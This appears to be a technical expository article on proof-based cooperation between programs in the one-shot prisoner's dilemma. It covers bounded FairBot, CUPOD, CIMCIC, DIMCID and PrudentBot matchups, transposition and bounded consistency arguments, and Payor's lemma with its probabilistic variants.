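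The theorems support this advice only by analogy. They show that a proof exists and that an exhaustive search finds it, but a company's directors don't search through proofs. For the argument to apply, Critch and colleagues say, a reasoner must be able to express numbers, computable functions and abbreviations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the effort they take. They think highly general reasoners will have these abilities, but leave it to later work to define "belief" and "derivation" broadly enough to cover reasoning other than formal proof.

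One version of FairBotₖ can cooperate without being certain of the opponent's action. It looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When k is large and q is at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these figures are 0.8 and 0.81.

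Critch and colleagues also compare the results to self-fulfilling prophecies in economics, such as currency crises that happen because investors expect them. Most models of such crises use repeated interaction, or assume an equilibrium without explaining how the players know one another's strategies. In a source-code game, the players know one another's strategies from the code, so one round is enough. This does not show that real crises work the same way. The paper quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who warned in 1996 that it is very hard to distinguish a self-fulfilling crisis from one that reasonable worries had made inevitable.

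### CUPOD against FairBot

Suppose first that neither program has a limit on proof length. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD defects if PA proves that FairBot defects.

| Action | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CUPOD | C | D | D |
| CUPOD against FairBot | D | C | C |

At world 0 both searches succeed, so FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. From world 1 on, FairBot's search fails because CUPOD defects at world 0, and CUPOD's search fails because FairBot cooperates there. FairBot therefore defects by default and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets −1. PA+1 proves this outcome, but PA does not.

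Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for FairBotₖ and CUPODₖ with large k, and listed it as Open Problem 3. The unlimited match does not settle the conjecture, because when a limited search fails, S can prove that it fails by checking every string. The question is whether such a proof can fit within k symbols. If it can, FairBotₖ might prove that CUPODₖ's search fails, and both would cooperate, or CUPODₖ might prove that FairBotₖ's search fails, and both would defect. Soundness rules out only the case in which FairBotₖ cooperates and CUPODₖ defects.

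The programs are mirror images, but Critch and colleagues point out that this does not prove they must act oppositely, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker that both programs use.

### Exchanging C and D in the proof system

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by building a proof system in which the exchange works. To their axiom that one action symbol equals 0 and the other 1, in either order, they added its mirror image, with the two symbols exchanged. The argument, which they call transposition, has five steps:

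1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The rules of logic do not depend on which symbol occurs, the axioms of PA contain neither symbol, and the action axiom turns into its mirror image, which is also an axiom. The result is a proof of the mirror-image sentence, and it has the same length because every symbol counts as one.
2. Exchange C and D in FairBotₖ's code, including the sentence it searches for. The result is CUPODₖ, with the same k.
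3. Exchange C and D in both programs of any match. Each program now searches for the mirror image of its old sentence, so by step 1 each search succeeds or fails as before. Both actions are therefore reversed.
4. Apply step 3 to FairBotₖ against CUPODₖ. FairBotₖ becomes CUPODₖ and CUPODₖ becomes FairBotₖ, so this is the same match with the players in the opposite order. CUPODₖ therefore takes the opposite action to FairBotₖ.
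5. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So FairBotₖ defects and CUPODₖ cooperates.

The result holds for every k, however small, whereas results that use Löb's theorem need k to be large.

One technical difficulty is that S refers to programs by their code numbers. Exchanging the action symbols in "program 4711 returns C" gives "program 4711 returns D", which is still about program 4711, not its mirror image. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name a program and its mirror image with the same number and distinguish them by the order of the two action symbols that follow it. Exchanging the symbols then turns the name of FairBotₖ into the name of CUPODₖ.

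A pair of CUPODs is also not a program equilibrium, because for large k each gets 0 against the other, and either player could get 3 by switching to FairBotₖ.

### How much depends on the symmetry

Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for their own S. In a system that defines C as 0 and D as 1, a proof that CUPODₖ cooperates might be one symbol shorter than the corresponding proof that FairBotₖ defects. For some k, only the shorter proof would then fit within the budget, so Step 1 and the rest of the argument would fail.

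Even so, the other two outcomes would be surprising in any system. Each requires a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails. If S could prove a contradiction in somewhat fewer than k symbols, that search would succeed, because anything follows from a contradiction. So a proof that the search fails could be extended, in a few more lines, to a proof that S has no contradiction of length up to about k. Whether a theory can prove this about itself in about k symbols is an open question called the bounded consistency problem. If it cannot, FairBotₖ defects and CUPODₖ cooperates for large k in asymmetric systems too.

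The two programs must also have the same budget. If CUPOD's budget is a number with more than k digits, its code is too long to fit in FairBotₖ's proofs, so FairBotₖ defects. If that budget is also large enough for a proof that records FairBotₖ's whole failed search, CUPOD proves that FairBotₖ defects, so it defects too.

### CIMCIC

CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation". Let a mean that CIMCICₖ cooperates with its opponent, and b that the opponent cooperates with CIMCICₖ. CIMCICₖ cooperates if a → b has a proof of at most k symbols, and otherwise defects. FairBotₖ also defects by default, but it needs a proof of the stronger sentence that its opponent cooperates.

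CIMCICₖ is unexploitable if S is sound. If it cooperates, then a is true and S has proved a → b, so b is true.

Its main results for large k are the same as FairBotₖ's:

- **CooperateBot.** S proves b, and therefore a → b, so both cooperate.
- **DefectBot.** Since b is false, a → b amounts to the claim that CIMCICₖ defects. If this had a short proof, CIMCICₖ would find it and cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and both defect.
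- **FairBotₖ.** A proof that both cooperate contains a proof of a, which FairBotₖ needs, and a proof of b, from which a → b follows. So if mutual cooperation has a short enough proof, both cooperate. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it does.
- **Another CIMCICₖ.** The same argument works for two CIMCICs with different code. One might expect a stand-off in which each waits for the other, but neither program needs the other to act first.

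Critch and colleagues also use Löb's theorem for a CIMCICₖ that meets an exact copy of itself, but this case doesn't need it. Here a and b are the same sentence, so a → b is a tautology, and k only has to be large enough for its proof.

Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC acts exactly like FairBot. If PA proves b, it also proves a → b. Conversely, if PA proves a → b, then CIMCIC cooperates, and PA can prove that it does because the proof of a → b can be verified within PA. PA therefore proves a, and so b.

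The second half of this argument can fail when proof length is limited, because checking a proof inside S can take far more symbols than the proof itself. CIMCICₖ can therefore cooperate in some matches where FairBotₖ finds no proof within the same limit. For example, suppose the opponent is a copier, a program that runs the other player's code and returns the same move. "If CIMCICₖ cooperates, the copier cooperates" has a short direct proof. FairBotₖ has to prove unconditionally that the copier cooperates, which requires Löb's theorem.

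What CIMCICₖ and CUPODₖ do against each other is Open Problem 5. CUPODₖ never exploits its opponent, which leaves three outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues prove what decides between them for large k:

| What the searches find | CUPODₖ | CIMCICₖ |
|---|---|---|
| CIMCICₖ proves that its cooperation implies CUPODₖ's | C | C |
| CUPODₖ proves that CIMCICₖ defects | D | D |
| Neither search succeeds | C | D |

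They also show that if either search succeeded, S would have a proof, about k symbols long, that S has no contradiction of length up to about k. So the problem remains open, but it now depends on bounded consistency. In the unlimited version, however, CIMCIC acts like FairBot, so CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects, as in the last row.

Transposition doesn't help here because the mirror image of CIMCICₖ is DIMDIDₖ, not CUPODₖ. DIMDIDₖ defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's. Transposition shows that, for every k, CIMCICₖ defects against DIMDIDₖ and DIMDIDₖ cooperates.

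### DIMCID

DIMCID stands for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". It cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect if DIMCID cooperates. Critch and colleagues intended it to pre-empt exploitation. In their Example 5.3(a), an easy exercise, DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, DIMCIDₖ defects against every opponent. Let d mean that DIMCIDₖ defects against a program X, and q that X defects against DIMCIDₖ. DIMCIDₖ searches for a proof of "if not d, then q", which is equivalent to "d or q".

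1. Suppose d has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "d or q", which has at most k symbols if k is large.
2. DIMCIDₖ finds this proof, or a shorter one, and defects. So d is true.
3. S can carry out steps 1 and 2 for all large k, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem S proves d, and DIMCIDₖ defects.

The argument does not depend on q. The opponent affects only how large k must be, since a longer program takes more symbols to describe.

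The mistake is easy to make because "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" sounds like a prediction. In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. Once DIMCIDₖ defects, the sentence "if DIMCIDₖ cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is therefore true, although CooperateBot never defects. If DIMCIDₖ cooperated, the sentence would be false and would have no proof, so cooperation is also self-consistent. As with two FairBots, the outcome depends on whether a proof exists. When k is small, no proof is short enough, and DIMCIDₖ does cooperate with CooperateBot.

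CIMCICₖ avoids this problem. Its condition is also an "if … then" sentence that is true whenever CIMCICₖ defects. But a proof that CIMCICₖ defects would make it cooperate, whereas a proof that DIMCIDₖ defects makes DIMCIDₖ defect.

The mirror image of DIMCIDₖ cooperates if it proves that its own defection would imply the opponent's cooperation, and defects otherwise. By symmetry, it always cooperates for large k, so every program that defects against it exploits it.

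The refutation also settles Open Problem 6, the match between FairBotₖ and DIMCIDₖ. For large k, DIMCIDₖ defects whatever FairBotₖ does. A sound S therefore cannot prove that DIMCIDₖ cooperates, so FairBotₖ defects too. Critch and colleagues had considered this problem very similar to Open Problem 5, since one search might succeed while the other fails. The 2022 paper is still correct that DIMCIDₖ and its copy both defect, and that DIMCIDₖ and CUPODₖ both defect.

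The following table gives the row program's action, then the column program's, for large k and equal budgets. The result for FairBotₖ and CUPODₖ assumes the symmetric proof system.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBotₖ | CUPODₖ | CIMCICₖ | DIMCIDₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBotₖ** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| **CUPODₖ** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | open | D, D |
| **CIMCICₖ** | C, C | D, D | C, C | open | C, C | D, D |
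| **DIMCIDₖ** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

### A third action

Critch and colleagues also propose a game with a third action, encroach (E), which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for mutual encroachment. If one player encroaches and the other cooperates, the encroacher gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2.

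Open Problem 10 is to find a program, called CDEBot, that aims for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches if both fail. It should cooperate with FairBotₖ and reach mutual defection with EUPODₖ, a program that encroaches unless it proves that its opponent defects. The second requirement is difficult because CDEBot defects only after its search for mutual cooperation fails, and EUPODₖ has to prove that the search fails.

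For modal agents without a limit on proof length, the task is impossible. FairBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it at every world, and EUPOD defects only if its opponent defects against it at every world. But a modal agent takes the same action against every opponent at world 0, so it cannot get both FairBot to cooperate and EUPOD to defect. A solution would have to use limits on proof length, perhaps by making CDEBot's searches so short that an opponent with a larger budget can prove they fail.

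## PrudentBot with a limit on proof length

Without a limit on proof length, PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues asked in their Open Problem 9 whether a computationally bounded version exists. They suspected that it might be easy to design with existing methods, but said it might need new theory.

The obvious candidate uses the same budget for both of PrudentBot's checks:

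```
PrudentBotₖ(X):
    if some string of at most k symbols proves [X(PrudentBotₖ) = C]
    and some string of at most k symbols proves [X(DefectBot) = D]:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

This program always halts, and it is unexploitable for the same reason FairBotₖ is. Duclaux and colleagues therefore count Open Problem 9 as answered. But nobody knows whether PrudentBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ, or even with a copy of itself.

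### Proving that a search fails

Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate because each can prove that the other's search succeeds. To cooperate with FairBotₖ, PrudentBotₖ must also prove that a search fails, because FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If S is sound, FairBotₖ's search does fail, but PrudentBotₖ has to prove this in at most k symbols.

A record of the whole search is far too long, and some failed searches of budget k have no certificate of at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

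1. Suppose the proof exists. Then AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so S has proved something false, which contradicts soundness.
2. So no such proof exists, the search fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. The sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols.
4. A certificate that the search failed would prove this sentence in a few more lines. If every failed search had a certificate short enough to leave room for those lines, step 3 would be false.

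AntiBot's sentence is a bounded form of Gödel's. It amounts to "this sentence has no proof of at most k symbols".

This does not settle PrudentBotₖ's case. AntiBot's search concerns its own result, whereas FairBotₖ's search against DefectBot concerns a plainly false sentence about a program that ignores its input. A short certificate might exist for a search like FairBotₖ's even if none exists for one like AntiBot's.

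### The bounded consistency problem

Con_S(n) denotes the sentence "S has no proof of a contradiction of at most n symbols". As in the match between FairBotₖ and CUPODₖ, a few more lines turn a proof that a search of budget k fails into a proof of Con_S(n) for some n close to k. Duclaux and colleagues worked out in Lean that if a program finds such a proof within k symbols, then S proves Con_S(k − O(log k)) in k + O((log k)²) symbols. Both correction terms come from writing out the number k in the extra lines, and both are small compared with k when k is large. The bounded consistency problem is whether S can prove its own consistency up to about k in about k symbols.

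The reduction also nearly works in the other direction. If S could prove Con_S(n), for an n slightly above k, in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would show that FairBotₖ finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof, combined with the short proof that DefectBot defects, would give a contradiction that Con_S(n) rules out.

Logicians have studied the length of such proofs since 1979, when Harvey Friedman showed that every proof of Con_T(n) in a theory T has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. He asked whether a proof of polynomial length exists. Pudlák showed in 1986 that one does for a large class of theories, including PA, and he reviews this result in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). A proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for these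 formulas and prove that every line of such a proof is true.

The lower bound comes from the sentence behind AntiBot. Let δ(n) mean "this sentence has no proof of at most n symbols". Any proof of δ(n) is longer than n symbols, because T could check a proof of at most n symbols and derive a contradiction, using E(n) symbols. T can therefore derive δ(n) from Con_T(m) with m about E(n), so a proof of Con_T(m) can't be much shorter than n symbols. For the theory S in the Lean project, the proven bound on the length of the check has degree 16, which gives ε of about 1/16. If m is a million, and ignoring constants, this shows only that a proof of Con_S(m) has more than two symbols.

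A stronger lower bound holds for proof systems that let a proof name an object with some property and refer to it later without restating the property. In these systems, the shortest proof of Con_T(n) has length at least a constant times n/(log n)². If T also has finitely many axioms and can code sequences, the shortest proof has length at most a constant times n.

Even these bounds do not determine what PrudentBotₖ does, because that depends on the constant factor. The search that must fail and the search for a proof that it fails both have budget k, so the shortest proof of Con_S(n) fits if it has n/2 symbols but not if it has 2n. Complexity theorists usually treat these two lengths as equivalent, because they want to know whether the length is polynomial. The factor may also depend on the format of proofs. Pudlák's proofs, unlike those in the Lean project, can reuse a line without adding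 to their length, so PrudentBotₖ might cooperate with its copy under one convention and defect under the other.

### What PrudentBotₖ does in each case

The table lists PrudentBotₖ's action first and the opponent's second, for large k. When one program needs a proof that another program's search fails, "fits" means that it finds one within its budget.

| Opponent | Proof does not fit | Proof fits |
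|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| FairBotₖ | D, D | C, C |
| Its own copy | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCICₖ | D, D | C, C |
| CUPODₖ | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDIDₖ | D, C | D, D |
| DIMCIDₖ | D, D | D, D |

Against CooperateBot the open problem is irrelevant. The sentence "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is false, so the DefectBot check fails whatever the budget.

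If the proof that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot exceeds the length limit, PrudentBotₖ can't find it and defects. FairBotₖ then finds no proof that PrudentBotₖ cooperates, so it defects too. The same happens between two copies of PrudentBotₖ. If the proof is within the limit, the DefectBot check succeeds, and cooperation then depends only on the Löbian circle, as in the unlimited case.

CUPODₖ passes the DefectBot check in both cases, because it defects against DefectBot after a successful search, and a short proof can show that the search succeeds. It remains open whether CUPODₖ can prove that PrudentBotₖ defects. The transposition argument that settled FairBotₖ against CUPODₖ doesn't help, since swapping cooperation and defection in CUPODₖ gives FairBotₖ, not PrudentBotₖ.

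Duclaux and colleagues calculated PrudentBotₖ's result against fourteen programs. In the first case it defects against all fourteen, as DefectBot would, but takes longer to run. However, CUPODₖ and DIMDIDₖ defect against DefectBot and cooperate with PrudentBotₖ, which gets 3 from each. PrudentBotₖ does cooperate with MirrorBot, a program that runs the opponent's code and copies its action. MirrorBot's defection against DefectBot can be proved by running one short program, without proving that a search fails.

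The same problem accounts for the 9 pairs, out of 78, that the Lean project leaves undecided. Each includes FairBotₖ or CIMCICₖ, and none includes PrudentBotₖ. One opponent, CupodTrollBot, defects if it proves that the other program's text is identical to CUPODₖ's, and otherwise cooperates. A human reader can easily see that it cooperates with FairBotₖ, because FairBotₖ's text differs from CUPODₖ's. But to prove this, FairBotₖ has to prove that CupodTrollBot finds no proof that the texts are identical, which again means proving that S has no short contradiction.

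In their later calculations, the researchers assume that such proofs do not fit within the budget. Under this assumption, FairBotₖ or CIMCICₖ defects against a cooperating opponent in all 9 pairs. The researchers call the assumption a convention, do not use it in any theorem, and repeat the calculations with the opposite assumption. Neither assumption has to hold for every large k, because the reduction treats each budget separately.

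### A larger budget for the DefectBot check

When proof length is unlimited, PrudentBot avoids the problem by running its DefectBot check in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues remark that with proof-length budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". Let PrudentBot(k, K) use budget k for the cooperation check and a much larger budget K for the DefectBot check. Like the use of PA+1, the larger budget does not make the program exploitable.

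A large K ensures that PrudentBot(k, K) finds the proof that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. FairBotₖ must also prove, with its own smaller budget, that this larger search succeeds, and it can't do so by writing out a proof longer than k. It can, however, prove that one exists:

1. If FairBotₖ's search against DefectBot fails, a complete record of the search is a proof that it fails. Its length is at most exponential in k.
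2. If the search succeeded, S would prove both that DefectBot cooperates and that it defects. Everything would then have a proof of little more than k symbols, including the sentence "FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot".
3. In both cases the sentence has a proof within K symbols, provided K is exponential in k with a suitable constant. S can carry out this argument once for all k, so the result for a particular k adds only a few symbols.
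4. The DefectBot check therefore provably succeeds, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem, applied to "both programs cooperate", shows that they do for all large k.

The same steps work for two copies of PrudentBot(k, K). Proving that a copy defects against DefectBot only requires proving that its cooperation check fails, and that check has the small budget k. The larger budget K therefore restores the 2014 results for PrudentBot against FairBotₖ and against a copy of itself.

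An exponential K has more digits than fit in the proofs FairBotₖ searches, so PrudentBot's code must compute K from k instead of spelling it out. A polynomial K would avoid this. Polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) exist by Pudlák's upper bound, but FairBotₖ also needs a proof that they are valid. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) shows that, for suitable theories T with finitely many axioms, even a weak theory of arithmetic proves for all n at once that a certain sequence of polynomial-length proofs does prove Con_T(n).

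The DefectBot check increases PrudentBot's running time. Against CooperateBot this check always fails, so PrudentBot(k, K) must go through every string of up to K symbols to gain one point. With an alphabet of two symbols, k = 1,000 and K = 1,000,000, the number of strings rises from about 10³⁰¹ to about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. Critch and colleagues suggested penalizing PrudentBot for its extra search in any study of populations.

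### Opponents with larger budgets still

Let L(m) be the length of the shortest proof that FairBotₘ's search against DefectBot fails. PrudentBot(k, K) cooperates with FairBotₘ only if L(m) is at most K. Friedman's lower bound implies that L(m) exceeds any fixed K once m is large enough, and both programs then defect. Two programs PrudentBot(k, K) and PrudentBot(m, M) cooperate only if K ≥ L(m) and M ≥ L(k), which is the counterpart of the condition on PA+a and PA+b in the unlimited case. Each programmer does best with a modest first budget and a large second one.

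The G-fair programs of *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* avoid this difficulty because their budgets grow with the length of the opponent's code. Letting K grow in the same way only partly helps PrudentBot. If FairBotₘ's code writes m in binary, a K exponential in the length of the code is enough. But a few characters of code can also define m as a tower of powers. For any computable rule that sets K from the code's length, some short program has a budget too large for the resulting K.

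If the programs may search for proofs in a stronger theory, they can handle all these opponents at once. Let S+1 be S with the added axiom that S is consistent. Pudlák points out that any theory proving the consistency of S has very short proofs of every Con_S(n), because it only has to substitute n into the general statement. A PrudentBot that runs its DefectBot check in S+1 therefore needs only a proof slightly longer than m written out to confirm that FairBotₘ defects against DefectBot, and S can verify that such a proof exists. The remark that no stronger system is available holds for the programs in the Lean project because they all search in S.

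The remaining case is an opponent that itself searches in S+1. Whether its search fails depends on the consistency of S+1, and S+1 has the same bounded consistency problem as S. A larger budget in S helps less here than before. Pudlák conjectures that S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+1}(n), and a proof of this would also show that P ≠ NP. Exponentially long proofs do exist if S+1 is consistent, but step 2 of the argument above fails, because a contradiction in S+1 need not give one in S. According to *Reflection principles*, even S+1 cannot prove of any given sequence of S-proofs that it establishes Con_{S+1}(n) for all n, so a FairBot over S+1 has no general argument that PrudentBot's check will succeed. A larger budget does not obviously remove this bounded counterpart of the original PrudentBot's failure to cooperate with the FairBot over PA+1.

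## Cooperation from Payor's lemma

Almost every proof of cooperation between proof-searching programs so far has used Löb's theorem. James Payor found a similar statement with a much shorter proof, and Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, used it to prove that a group of agents cooperates. For any sentence x, Payor's lemma states that

if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

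Löb's theorem has the same conclusion, but assumes PA ⊢ □x → x. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, gives the proof of Payor's lemma in six steps:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, first and second derivability conditions |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the lemma's assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
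| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4, first condition |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

The proof of Löb's theorem also uses the third condition, □φ → □□φ, and a self-referential sentence from the diagonal lemma. Payor's proof uses neither, so the lemma holds for any box that satisfies the first two conditions.

For provability in PA, the lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem. Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so x already follows from that theorem. The assumptions of the lemma and the theorem are equivalent, because Löb's axiom □(□x → x) → □x is the converse of line 2. The lemma could be more useful for other notions of proof or belief where Löb's theorem fails.

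### A group that checks itself

Critch's theorem concerns three agents, each of which searches for proofs in its own extension of PA. Let a, b and c be the sentences that the first, second and third agents cooperate, and let E be a ∧ b ∧ c, "everyone cooperates". Let □₁, □₂ and □₃ stand for provability in the three theories, and let □ₑφ mean that all three theories prove φ. The agents' code must let PA prove three implications:

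- □₁(□ₑE → E) → a
- □₂(□ₑE → E) → b
- □₃(□ₑE → E) → c

Together they give □ₑ(□ₑE → E) → E. The combined box □ₑ satisfies the first two derivability conditions because each of the three boxes does. PA therefore proves E by Payor's lemma, and everyone cooperates.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □E → E as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Each agent cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy in this sense. A FairBot in the same position would need a proof that the other two agents cooperate.

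One reader noticed that, under this condition, an agent would also cooperate if it proved that there is no proof of E, because an "if … then" sentence is true when its first part is false. The reader thought this was a self-destructive property to build into an agent. The reply was that no agent can find such a proof, for the same reason that PA never proves that any sentence is unprovable.

Critch estimates that his proof takes roughly 6 lines of logic, compared with roughly 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The comparison is fair only if the proof of Löb's theorem is included, since a program that already has the theorem as a lemma needs one application of it to prove that two FairBots cooperate. Lines of logic are also a poor guide to the number of symbols in a formal proof. Line 5 of Payor's proof, like a similar step in Löb's, requires checking an earlier proof inside PA, and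 that check can be far longer than the earlier proof.

### The same FairBot again

For two players, Payor's condition gives a program with the rule

a ↔ □(□a → b),

where a means that the program cooperates and b that its opponent does. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls this program a Payorian FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that a proof of its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. Its actions on the chain of worlds are:

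| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Payorian FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | C | D | D |

At world 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the program cooperates. Since □a holds but DefectBot defects, □a → b is false at world 0. The program therefore defects from world 1 on.

FairBot has exactly the same rows, and this is true against every opponent. Suppose the opponent first defects at world m. Both programs cooperate up to and including world m. At world m, □a holds and b fails, so both programs defect at all later worlds. Payor proved the equivalence a ↔ □b in a comment under Critch's post:

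1. If PA proves b, it proves □a → b, so the program cooperates.
2. Conversely, suppose the program cooperates. PA then proves □a → b and, by checking this proof, also proves a.
3. By checking the proof of a in turn, PA proves □a, and therefore b.

*My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, a July 2026 follow-up to the Kripke-frames post, reaches the same conclusion.

Payor's rule therefore doesn't describe a new program in PA, but it changes how one can prove cooperation. The Kripke-frames post assumes that a program defects and looks for a contradiction in the worlds this requires. With Payor's rule the contradiction appears two worlds down, compared with four when its author used the self-referential sentence from Löb's proof. He interprets the first of these worlds as one player imagining the other, and the second as the imagined player imagining the first player. The regress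 stops there because the imagined player takes the first player's cooperation as given.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* retells this argument with days in place of worlds. If "provably" means "yesterday", FairBot becomes Tit-for-Tat, and two such players who have always defected will go on defecting. Payor's rule becomes "defect today only if the other player betrayed me yesterday", where betraying means defecting against someone who cooperated the day before. If you defect today, the other player must have betrayed you yesterday, so you cooperated the day before. But the other player could defect yesterday only if you had betrayed them the day before, which means you defected that day. This is a contradiction, so both players cooperate from the second day of following the rule.

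1. I betrayed you yesterday, so you had cooperated the day before.
2. I defected yesterday only because you had betrayed me the day before.
3. So on that day you both cooperated and defected, which is impossible.

The argument doesn't assume a first day, and each step uses only the day before, so it needs neither Löb's theorem nor the third derivability condition.

### The Payor-style PrudentBot

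The PrudentBot that examines only its actual opponent, which the author of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed in the comments under his post, has the rule

p ↔ □(□p → b) ∧ □(□¬p → ¬b).

where p means that the program cooperates. He saw that it failed when he worked out the match between the Payorian FairBot and DefectBot, which he had not done before. Proving that the FairBot defects there takes a consistency assumption, and the new PrudentBot would need the same assumption inside its search. Assuming consistency outside the search is not enough.

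The chain of worlds shows that the rule makes the program defect against every opponent, including its own copy. At world 0, both □p and □¬p hold, so the two conditions require the opponent both to cooperate and to defect there. One condition must therefore fail, and the program defects from world 1 on.

The original PrudentBot fixed this by running its second check in PA+1. Doing the same here replaces the second condition with □(¬□⊥ → (□¬p → ¬b)), which requires nothing at world 0. The program cooperates at world 0, so □¬p is false from world 1 on, and the condition requires nothing there either. The modified program is therefore FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

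No other repair of this kind can work, because Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent whose rule mentions only the two players must cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot. The same theorem rules out SharkBot, a program of this type that a commenter expected to cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. The Kripke-frames post gives up on writing such formulas and proposes starting from an algorithm in which one part predicts the consequences of each action and another chooses.

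### Limits on proof length

Runnable programs need a limit on proof length in both boxes. Suppose an agent cooperates if it finds a proof, of at most K symbols, of "if E has a proof of at most j symbols, then E". In a comment, Critch sketched a bounded version of the lemma in which K is larger than j, but said he had not written out the calculations. Line 2 of the proof requires K to be slightly larger than j, because it turns a proof of x into a slightly longer proof of □x → x.

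But if K is too large, the agent cooperates with DefectBot. In that match E is false, and S, the theory in which the agent searches, can prove that E has no proof of at most j symbols by checking every such string. This refutes the first part of the implication, so the implication is provable. Gödel's theorem rules out this mistake for the unlimited agent, but it does not apply when j is fixed. The agent is safe only if K is smaller than the length of the shortest proof that S has no contradiction of about j symbols. The bounded consistency problem is whether K can meet this condition and still be larger than j.

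Another comment proposes the opposite order. Its program looks for a proof of length i, up to k, that the opponent cooperates if the program's own cooperation has a proof of i + C symbols, where C is a constant. This is safer because the program cooperates once it finds this proof, and S can prove that it does by checking the proof. If this second proof fits within i + C symbols and S is sound, the opponent cooperates. A constant is probably too small, since the Lean project's bound on the length of such checks is a polynomial of degree 16.

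With the larger limit on the inside, line 2 of Payor's proof no longer follows. Two copies still cooperate for large k, but the natural way to prove this uses the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) gives five related designs, and he later added that they may be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

### Replacing proof with high probability

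Barasz and colleagues left open how their results might extend to programs that reason probabilistically. Demski, in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), points out that whether two proof-searching programs cooperate can depend on the choice between PA and PA+1, although someone confident that both theories are sound should hardly care which one a program uses.

Let B(x) mean that an agent assigns x a probability above some threshold c, such as 0.9. Löb's axiom fails if B replaces the box. Suppose the agent assigns a probability near 0 to a coin landing heads, and knows this. It is then confident that "if I believe heads, it will be heads", since it knows the first part is false, but it does not believe heads.

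The proof of Löb's theorem fails at the second derivability condition. If φ → ψ and φ both have probability above c, then ψ is only guaranteed to have probability above 2c − 1, which is 0.8 when c is 0.9. Each use of the condition lowers the threshold. Payor's proof uses the condition only in line 2, where x implies □x → x by logic alone. A sentence is never more probable than one it implies, so the threshold stays the same.

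Demski used this observation in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) to prove that if ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof makes two assumptions about a theory that can talk about its own probabilities:

1. If the theory proves φ, it proves that φ has probability 1.
2. If the theory proves φ → ψ, it proves that φ is at most as probable as ψ.

These axioms are consistent, but only because one could assign probability 1 to every sentence, including contradictions. Ruling this out requires further axioms, such as that refutable sentences have probability 0. Demski did not know whether the enlarged set is consistent, because the theory can also express sentences like "this sentence has probability below 0.5".

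Kumar tried to settle the matter with a logic that Paul Christiano proposed in 2012, which is known to be consistent. It has a reflection principle: if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two rational numbers, then the statement that it lies between them has probability 1. Kumar derived both rules that Payor's proof needs by assuming that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. Demski replied that this assumption is false. The sentence L, "L has probability less than 1", must get probability 1 in Christiano's logic, but it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later called the framing of his post "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its intuitions.

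Replacing "the theory proves" with "has probability 1" throughout preserves part of the result. The six lines then hold, except possibly when x has a probability of exactly c, a case the reflection principle does not cover. But the conclusion is only that mutual cooperation has probability 1, and a sentence with probability 1 can be false, as in the case of L.

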